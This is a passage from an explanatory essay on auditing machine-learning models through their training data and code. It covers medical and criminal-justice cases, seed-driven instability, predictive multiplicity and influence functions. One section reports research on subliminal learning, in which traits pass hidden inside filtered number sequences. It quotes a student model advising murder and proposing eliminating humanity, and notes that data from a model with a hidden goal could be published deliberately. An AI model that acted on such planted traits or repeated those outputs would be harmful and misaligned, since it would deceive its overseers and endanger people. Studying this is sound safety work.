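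Generative AI has also made it easier to alter images. *RoentMod* (2026) describes software that adds a chosen abnormality to a normal chest X-ray. In tests on existing foundation models and models that check for many conditions at once, adding one abnormality also raised the predicted probability of others. Some of these increases may be reasonable, because fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia. The software may also change more of the image than intended.

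Vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, can also use clues in the question as a shortcut. "Which part of the lung has pneumonia?" implies that the patient has pneumonia, and if most cases in the training data were in the lower part, "the lower part" will often be correct. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions without the picture. If the score barely falls, the test provides little evidence about whether the model can read an X-ray.

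### Whether a trial is enough

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a blanket rule that medical AI must be explainable. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as a consistency argument: if medicine accepts a drug with an unknown mechanism because studies have established its benefit, it should accept an opaque model on the same terms.

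London also points out that explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved the theory. The record of heatmaps strengthens his case, since a hospital that rejected an accurate model because it lacked a heatmap would give up a real benefit for an explanation that might be wrong.

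A trial covers only the settings it sampled. If a hospital group had tested the pooled pneumonia network on new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH, it would have measured an AUC of 0.931 and would not have found the lower figure of 0.815 in Indiana. Drug trials have a similar problem because their participants differ from other patients, but a network's output, unlike a drug's effect on the body, can also depend on the X-ray equipment.

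Equipment can affect a model's predictions even within one hospital. Mount Sinai used portable scanners from one manufacturer on its wards and from another in its emergency department, and a network could distinguish the two sets of X-rays every time. Pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department. A model that had learned to use the scanner type to predict pneumonia would change its predictions if the hospital swapped the scanners, even with the same patients. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference between the scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

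London's supporters can answer that this is a reason for broader trials, not for explanations. A Lancet article quoted in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) takes that position and calls for validation in as many different populations as possible. It cites acetaminophen as another drug whose workings remain disputed. That position seems right, but the studies actually done have often provided much weaker evidence. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, observed that most studies had used past data outside the clinic, that they tended to measure stand-ins for patients' health, and that researchers had run only a handful of randomized trials.

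The choice of outcome measured matters as much as the number of hospitals tested. A network that detects chest tubes could pass an accuracy test at every hospital in the country. It would probably fail a trial that measured whether patients recovered sooner, because doctors have already treated the patients it identifies.

DeGrave and colleagues disagree with London and want explanations to be required before clinical use. Their experiments support a more limited role for explanations in helping researchers decide where to run a trial. Once researchers know that a COVID detector responds to left-right markers, they can test it at a hospital that uses the same markers for every patient, sick or healthy.

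## Two hospital risk models: when the training data gave the answer

Hospitals also use models whose inputs are named items from patients' records, such as age or last year's medical bills. In two well-known cases, researchers worked out what was wrong with such a model from its data, without relying on its code. These cases are the best evidence that training data can be a good substitute for source code.

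### Sicker patients with the same score

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a risk score in the top 3% for the extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

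Researchers who study commercial scores usually have little data beyond the scores themselves. This team also had the insurance claims used to compute them, the label, and medical records showing how ill the patients turned out to be. The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

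The software did not use race as an input, so nobody could have found the problem by changing a patient's race and running it again. The problem came from the label the model was trained to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care the following year. The developers used cost as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, less trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

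Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each have $8,000 in annual costs, so a perfect predictor of cost would give them the same score. This can happen even if the model has no information about race, because last year's costs are among its inputs and reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

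### What the code would have added

The code that trained the model presumably contains a line like this:

```
label = total_cost_next_year
```

An auditor who found that line in the code would have found the cause. But the researchers already knew the label, and the line looks harmless because sicker people generally do cost more. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used products of this kind by how well they predicted cost. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares cost with illness for Black and white patients, and the figures for that are in the records.

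To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
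| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group.

The study's abstract gives a larger figure: a remedy would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relied on illness data that no model could have had in advance, and it never moved a sicker white patient above the cutoff. The 26.7% figure is therefore a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

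The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the problem. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the label combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The new label is still a proxy because the records include only diagnosed conditions, and people who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their records show.

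### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a system that learned if-then rules, which was less accurate but easy to read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

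Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, says in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting, and the doctors said it was probably a true pattern. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in someone with pneumonia that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner, as Caruana (2017) notes in his slides for the talk *Transparent ML*.

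Suppose pneumonia patients with asthma are treated in intensive care, where 8% die, but 20% would die under ordinary treatment. If 11% of other pneumonia patients die, the records would correctly show a lower death rate for patients with asthma. A hospital that sent them home because of this would withdraw the treatment that had kept their death rate low.

Testing a model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the patients with asthma among them had also received intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would have scored better on that test. In slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that such a model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

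The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It knew of ways to fix the asthma problem, such as leaving out the asthma field or retraining without the asthma patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could then have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but represented it as a single weight that anyone could change.

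Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had learned the asthma pattern, but do not report testing this. The team could easily have tested it by changing only the asthma field in patient records and comparing the predictions. They could have tested every other field the same way, though combinations of fields would have been much harder to cover. The decision not to use the networks was cautious and reasonable for a trial on real patients, but the networks were less opaque than that decision might suggest.

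### How to read an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to records of 14,199 of the project's pneumonia patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so an extra year of age has to add the same amount to the score at 30 as at 80. A generalized additive model instead gives each input its own curve, and adds up the values read off the curves:

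```
score = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(temperature) + ...
risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^−score)
```

A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Age contributes −0.27 to the score for patients under 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old who is average in every other way has a score of −2.2 + 0.35 = −1.85, or a risk of 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the score to at least −0.85 and the risk to at least 30%.

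A doctor can check this kind of model one curve at a time, because the contribution of age does not depend on the patient's temperature. In a neural network, by contrast, each intermediate unit can mix all the inputs. Caruana and colleagues did add ten terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as colored grids. The grid for age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients.

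Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too, and an expert could fix that by setting its curve to zero. The curves also revealed patterns the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got faster or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero.

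All of this had been in the data for 20 years. In his 2017 slides, Caruana warns that most data contains "unexpected landmines" and is much too difficult to understand fully, which is why he wants models to be readable. The asthma case is weaker support for inspecting data than the hospital score is, because nobody noticed the pattern in the records until someone fitted a readable model to them, and the explanation came from doctors.

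### Questioning a model and questioning a person

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination can be easier to prove when a model makes a decision than when a person does. One of them, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, also worked on the hospital study. They accept that nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its code. But investigators can ask whether a gap between groups comes from the label, the inputs developers made available or the training procedure. They can change one of these and retrain the model, as the hospital researchers did with the label.

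Their example is a police department that wants to hire good officers. To train a model, the department has to define "good". If it chooses the number of arrests, the model will favor applicants who are likely to make many arrests, and the department may end up with fewer officers who get along with the community. A court can ask whether arrests were a reasonable measure. A human recruiter might never have to state what they were looking for and, if asked, might lie or not know.

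The hospital study offers some evidence for this view. Enrollment in the program depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a little of the bias, and researchers can't retrain them with a different label to find out why, as they could with a model.

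Kleinberg and colleagues' approach depends on rules that require companies to store the training data and every other component of a model, and to let investigators experiment with them. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their approach does not suit systems that retrain constantly, such as search engines, unless the law requires companies to keep a record of each version.

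They go further and say that the real fear is the human choices about data and labels, not what happens inside the black box. This claim fits the hospital score better than it fits the X-ray networks, whose developers chose a sensible label but still got models that could exploit information about which hospital an image came from.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, thinks important decisions should rest on readable models from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation added afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them can't tell which.

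As an alternative to COMPAS, she gives this model, which a computer derived from the Broward County data:

```
if age 18–20 and male:                       predict arrest
else if age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offenses:    predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offenses:          predict arrest
else:                                        predict no arrest
```

She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. The method behind it searches for the rule list that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for example, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

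Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, especially when the data consists of meaningful, named fields. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped more, because it let the team find mistakes in the data. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version of this rule would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She admits that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies have an incentive to sell models whose workings are secret.

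One objection to using the less accurate model is that some patients may die as a result. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* summarizes the view of Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This objection is serious when the gap between the models is as large as 0.86 to 0.77.

The additive model's results do not fully answer it, because Caruana and colleagues tested the model on a different set of the project's patients, where the networks had a smaller lead over logistic regression, only about 0.02. On that set the additive model roughly matched the networks, scoring 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

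In a larger test, the researchers predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The additive model scored 0.783, the same as the best black box they tried. But it had more than 4,000 terms, and they could discuss only the top six for each of three patients. It is debatable whether a model of that size is still readable. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for such models, argues that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and that these models need explaining too.

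Recent comparisons on tables of data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated newer additive models and disputed the assumption that black boxes predict better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that evidence as strong. It also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found none consistently best for yes/no predictions, so a developer who gives up after trying one readable method may have missed a better one.

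*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a large pretrained network so that users can see how much weight each past case gets in a prediction. Across 55 datasets, the modified network's average accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model's. Users still can't see why the network treats two cases as similar, so the model is only partly readable.

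Other results favor black boxes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models on 51 datasets and got the best results by combining many models, which makes the resulting system very hard to interpret. But their main ranking is based on how often one model beats another, so a model can rank low while losing by tiny margins. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset. If this result holds, interpretable models can be more accurate than the standard ones suggest.

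A black box can also help build a readable model. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used records of 220,341 Scottish patients to predict falls and related injuries. They trained a black box, applied SHAP to it, and used the results to decide which inputs to drop or combine in a standard readable model. With all 409 inputs available, this cut the readable model from 423 parameters to 129 and raised its score from 0.713 to 0.722 on a scale similar to the AUC. SHAP's unreliability matters less here than it would for a refused loan applicant, because the researchers could check its suggestions by testing the finished model on other patients.

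For records with named fields, the loss of accuracy is therefore often small and sometimes zero. Rudin's milder proposal seems easier to defend, since a hospital can't judge whether a black box is worth having until someone has measured that loss.

### What the inspectors had to work with

The pneumonia data had only 46 fields, so a doctor could go through them one by one and see at once that asthma should not protect anyone. The hospital score used far more inputs, but the researchers did not have to examine each one because the fault was in a single explicit label, which they could compare with a second outcome, illness, for the same patients. The pneumonia records did not show how patients with asthma would have fared without intensive care, the outcome that mattered most, so the team had to rely on what the doctors knew. Images and free text have no "asthma" field for a doctor to question,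 and researchers have since produced training data that looks harmless on inspection but still changes how a model behaves.

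## Owls and random seeds: when the training data does not settle the behaviour

In the hospital score and pneumonia cases, the faults were in the data, where people who knew medicine could recognize them. But someone who has all of a model's training data and source code may still not know what it will decide about a particular person. Training starts from random parameters, and a different random start can lead to a different decision. Data generated by one model can also pass on a trait of that model to another model trained on it, even when the data looks clean to every reader.

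### Two screeners from the same records

The job screener described earlier could rely on either the employment gap or the missing referral if the two always went together in the old applications. Suppose recruiters rejected everyone who had both and advanced everyone else, and the company trains a very simple model on these records:

```
score = w1 × gap + w2 × no_referral
```

As before, the label is 1 for a rejection and 0 otherwise, and the cutoff is 0.5. In the old records the two fields are always both 1 or both 0, so the model fits perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 1. For the same reason, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If w1 starts at 0.6 and w2 at 0, training adds 0.2 to each, and they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If w1 starts at 0 and w2 at 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8.

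The two models give the same results for every old application. Then someone with both a gap and a referral applies. The first model scores the application 0.8 and the company rejects it, while the second scores it 0.2 and a recruiter reads it. Neither the code nor the records give any reason to prefer one result over the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses examples held back from the same data. One run may produce a model that relies heavily on a shortcut, and the next a model that hardly uses it. The pneumonia networks had a different problem. Recognizing the hospital improved their test scores, so training would tend to favor that shortcut every time.

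### A kidney warning and the time of day

One system that D'Amour and colleagues examined uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. The records covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, including the starting parameters. All 15 versions scored in the mid-30s on a scale where a perfect model would score 100, and at any given time of day the best and worst were only about 1.2 points apart.

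The researchers suspected that the networks were using the hospital's routines as a clue. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood creatinine levels, which most patients have measured in a routine morning test. A test later in the day often means staff are already watching the patient closely. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but among records with a creatinine measurement, the rate was 5 to 6% before noon and about 9% after it. A hospital could remove that clue by changing its schedule.

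The researchers tested how much the networks relied on such clues by moving records to a different time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The gap between the best and worst versions grew to 1.6–2.0 points. That is a small change, and much of the gap came from the network designs rather than the seeds.

The effect of the seed is clearer in individual decisions. The researchers compared two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds. When they moved early-morning records to the afternoon and deleted the extra blood tests, 1,794 decisions changed in the first network and 1,970 in the second. Only 526 of these changes were the same in both. The test data included about 333,000 early-morning creatinine measurements, so each network changed only about half a percent of its decisions. But most of the first network's changes were warnings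 that disappeared, and the seed largely determined which patients lost them.

A network trained without the time-of-day field scored as high as the others. The researchers could still recover the time of day from that network's internal numbers with 85% accuracy, because it can be inferred from other fields in the records. An inspector who finds that the developers deleted a field therefore can't conclude that the model has no access to the information.

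Language models can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from different seeds and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally accurate, but they differed widely in how closely they linked occupations with men or women. The correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

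The researchers conclude that the result of such a test describes one trained model, not the training procedure. An audit can therefore go out of date when a company retrains its model, even if the data and code stay the same.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about people

In the kidney experiment, the researchers had to alter the records to bring out the differences. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, found differences without altering any records. They simulated patients whose true risk they knew and trained the same neural network 100 times on the same 500 patients, changing only the seed. Accuracy stayed at about 73%. But for patients with a true risk of 40 to 50%, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single person typically spanned about 14 percentage points. Logistic regression, fitted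 with a method that involves no random choices, gave each patient the same estimate every time.

Miller and Blume say that changing the seed has an effect comparable to drawing a new set of training patients. That seems too strong for this experiment, in which new sets of 500 patients spread the same network's estimates over 49 points. The practical effect also depends on the doctor's cutoff for treatment. In real data on heart attacks, the estimates varied most for patients at high risk of dying, who were usually far above the 7% cutoff, so most of the variation would not have changed the decision.

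In yes/no decisions, this problem is called predictive multiplicity. Competing models with nearly the same accuracy give some people different predictions. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measure it in two ways in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced the best model with a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competitor.

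They applied both measures to 5,380 defendants from the data ProPublica collected on COMPAS. They trained their own weighted sums to predict rearrest from facts such as age, sex and prior offenses, and did not study the COMPAS formula itself. The best weighted sum was wrong about 32.7% of the defendants. They then searched all the weighted sums that were at most one percentage point less accurate. One of these changed 17% of the best one's predictions, and 44% of the defendants would have received a different prediction from at least one of them.

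For a defendant in that 44%, the prediction depends on which of several defensible models the developer happened to choose. In the data on violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of Black defendants, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

These figures describe the most extreme models that a deliberate search could find. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 models with ordinary software, varying only its settings, discrepancy fell to 7% and ambiguity to 10%. A developer who retrains a model a few times will probably see less disagreement than a full search would reveal, and may wrongly conclude that there is little.

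Evidence from Catalonia looks more reassuring at first sight. Prisons there have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of more than 17,500 releases to build 78 alternatives of similar accuracy, each a simple points system that people can read. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Although the models weighted the same facts quite differently, two picked at random agreed about 91% of the time. Most disagreements involved people with scores near the cutoff.

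But the 78 models all agreed about only 70% of the people, so the choice of model could still affect the other 30%. That share is not far below the 44% in the COMPAS data, and a search of every possible model might have found a larger one. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements they imposed partly explain why their models agreed so often. For example, progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score.

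They propose settling disagreements in the prisoner's favor by giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43.0% for models chosen for accuracy alone. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, up from 17.0%. The policy suits decisions that punish people, but in a program like the one that offered extra nurses to high-risk patients, it would deny help to people in doubtful cases.

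### Number sequences from a model that favors owls

In all these experiments, an inspector could read the training data and see which facts a model might use. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case where an inspector cannot do this. They released their study in 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026.

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Cloud and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to prefer owls and had it produce training data made up only of number sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of a sequence the teacher has to continue. The researchers filtered out any reference to owls and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it answered "owl" more than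 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. They called the effect subliminal learning.

The neutral teacher is a control that rules out the possibility that training on any list of numbers would make a model favor owls. In another control, the researchers shuffled the numbers across the teacher's responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, so the signal there was mostly in the order of the numbers rather than in a few numbers that stood for owls.

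The effect also did not appear when the student and teacher started from different parameters. If the sequences had contained a coded message about owls, a capable model of another type might have picked it up. The result suggests that the signal in the numbers depends on how a particular model is built.

The method also worked with a more worrying trait. Live Science reports that one student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him in his sleep.

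### Why copying numbers can also copy a preference

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. A model with just two parameters, p and q, is enough to follow the argument. Suppose p and q determine both how strongly the model favors owls and which number it writes:

```
owl    = p + q
number = 3 × p + q
```

1. The teacher's developers train it to favor owls. Both parameters affect the owl score equally, so training raises each of them by, say, 0.1.
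2. This also changes the teacher's number, which rises by 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4.
3. The student starts from the original p and q and trains only on the number, which is 0.4 too low. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the number. With a step size of 0.05, p rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.06, and q rises by 0.05 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.02.
4. The student's owl score has now risen by 0.08, although nobody trained it on owls.

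Whatever the numbers, imitating the teacher never moves the student in the opposite direction overall. The direction can be checked by multiplying the teacher's change in each parameter by the student's change and adding the results, which here gives 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.008. A negative total would mean the student was moving in the opposite direction. But the total always equals the step size times the square of the gap in outputs, here 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008, so it can't be negative. The same holds for millions of parameters and for any output the student copies, even one unrelated to owls.

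The calculation works because both models use p and q in the same way. Suppose another company's model has the same owl formula but computes its number as −3 × p + q. Raising its number by the same method would lower p by 0.06 and raise q by 0.02, so its owl score would fall by 0.04.

In a real network, the effect of each parameter changes during training, so the guarantee covers only small steps. It also doesn't cover the size of the effect. If the teacher's training had left its numbers unchanged, the student would have learned nothing about owls.

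*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes another experiment from the study that is closer to the theorem. The teacher was trained to recognize handwritten digits, but its network also had a few spare outputs that were not trained. These changed anyway because they shared most of the network with the digit outputs. A student with the same starting parameters was then trained to copy only the spare outputs, using images of random noise. Its training data contained no digits or labels, yet it gained some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits.

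### How closely related the models must be

A shared starting point is enough for the effect under the theorem's conditions, but the theorem does not prove that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because otherwise the two models would not connect the same preferences to the same patterns of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers had trained several versions under controlled conditions. They counted how often a student ended up favoring the teacher's animal more than every student in a comparison group did, and by how much:

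| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference passed much more often than chance would explain between models that shared neither property, so a shared start is not necessary. The effect was usually tiny, although the largest gain in the last group was 61 points. Tang and colleagues add that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also made the students worse at ordinary language. The original finding therefore holds as a rule of thumb for number sequences, where a strong effect usually requires closely related models.

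Researchers have repeated the basic result with open models from Alibaba and Google, but they disagree about what causes it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another account. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in some direction, such as towards owls. When the teacher was steered this way, its students always learned a vector close to the teacher's, even when their answers did not reveal the preference. If that result holds more widely, asking a student about its favorite animal could miss a trait it has partly acquired.

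*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, so a few stray outputs from another model are unlikely to have much effect. A press release on Nature Asia says that favorite animals and trees are simple traits, and that researchers still need to find out how more complex ones might pass between models.

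### What an inspector could still find

Nobody would guess from reading the number sequences that they came from a model that favored owls, though a statistician might notice something in them. Even tracing the student's answer to particular training examples would lead only to more lists of numbers.

Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's responses. They then made new sequences by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies, so their order carried no information. These sequences still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models. This differs from the shuffling result in GPT-4.1 nano, possibly because these models were much smaller and had not been trained as chatbots.

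When the frequencies of certain numbers carry the trait, an inspector could compare the data with numbers from an unaltered copy of the teacher and see that something had changed. But the inspector would need that copy, and could not tell from an excess of certain numbers whether the teacher favored owls or violence.

Sometimes the text is only part of the training data. In a common form of training, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears, after removing bears and related words from the text. It worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different families. This result is easier to explain than the owl experiment, because the teacher's probabilities included one for "bear" even where the text did not contain the word. When the researchers excluded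 the probabilities for animal names from training, the effect shrank sharply, so an inspector who received only the text would have missed most of the evidence.

No other model generated the records behind the hospital score or RisCanvi, so none of this is a reason to doubt them. It matters more to companies that train new language models on the outputs of their own earlier ones, because those models may be closely related. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the nonprofit FAR.AI who reviewed the study for Nature, told Live Science that someone could deliberately publish useful-looking data from a model with a hidden goal. He considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest companies.

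Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine where models and training data come from, as well as how models behave. An inspector would then ask which model produced the data and whether that model shares an ancestor with the student. People may answer these questions honestly and still be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models did not have different starting parameters, as they were supposed to, so the researchers had to train their own.

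## Tracing one output back to training documents

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find the training examples that led to a particular output. An inspector cannot identify those examples just by knowing where the training data came from. In principle, attribution could give a rejected applicant a list of the past applications that contributed most to the rejection, or give a patient a similar list of other people's X-rays.

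### Leaving one example out

The obvious way to find out whether a training example affected an output is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the output changes. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from this test but call retraining for each removed example "prohibitively slow". A company that trained its model on 100,000 old applications would have to train 100,000 more models to find out how each application affected a single rejection.

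A different random start can also change the output, as it did with the kidney warnings, so a tester has to keep all the random choices the same or average over many runs. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different example.

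Removing one training example to test its effect can mislead when other examples repeat it. Suppose a screener learned from 50 old applications to reject people with an employment gap. Removing any one of them leaves 49, so the screener still rejects an applicant with a gap, and each application seems to have had no effect even though together they caused the rejection.

### An estimate without retraining

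Koh and Liang avoid retraining by using a technique from statistics, the influence function. They calculate how fast the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly less, and assume that the shift continues at that rate until the example counts for nothing. For a model with one parameter, the formula is:

```
change in error on the test case  ≈  1/n × g_test × 1/H × g_z
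```

The test case is the input whose output needs explaining, and z is the training example to remove. With n training examples, removing one takes away 1/n of the total weight. The gradient g_z is the rate at which the error on z rises as the parameter increases, and g_test is the same rate for the test case. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training error curves upward around the parameter's best value. If H is large, even a small move away from that value raises the average error substantially, so removing z changes the parameter very little.

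Suppose a hospital's model has one parameter, the length of stay it predicts for every patient. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual stay. It learned from 100 patients who stayed five days on average, so it predicts five days. One of those patients, z, stayed 25 days. A new patient stays seven days, so the error is (5 − 7)² = 4.

```
g_z    = 2 × (5 − 25) = −40
g_test = 2 × (5 − 7)  = −4
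H      = 2
change ≈ 1/100 × (−4) × 1/2 × (−40) = 0.80
```

The formula predicts that removing z would raise the error by 0.80. Retraining is easy here and gives the average of the other 99 patients, 475 / 99 = 4.80 days. The new error is (4.80 − 7)² = 4.85, an actual rise of 0.85.

With more parameters, each gradient becomes a list of numbers and H becomes a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model that recognizes handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted changes closely matched the results of retraining. They also found that an influential example can lower the model's confidence in the correct answer, as some images of a 7 did for another image of a 7.

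### What the estimates measure in a deep network

The formula assumes that the parameters have one best setting and that training has reached it. Deep networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported that the estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones.

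*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) argued that influence functions measure how sensitive the finished model is to a document, which may differ from the effect of retraining the model without it. They approximate the result of adjusting the finished model to do slightly better on that document, with one penalty for changing its outputs on the other training examples and another for moving its parameters far.

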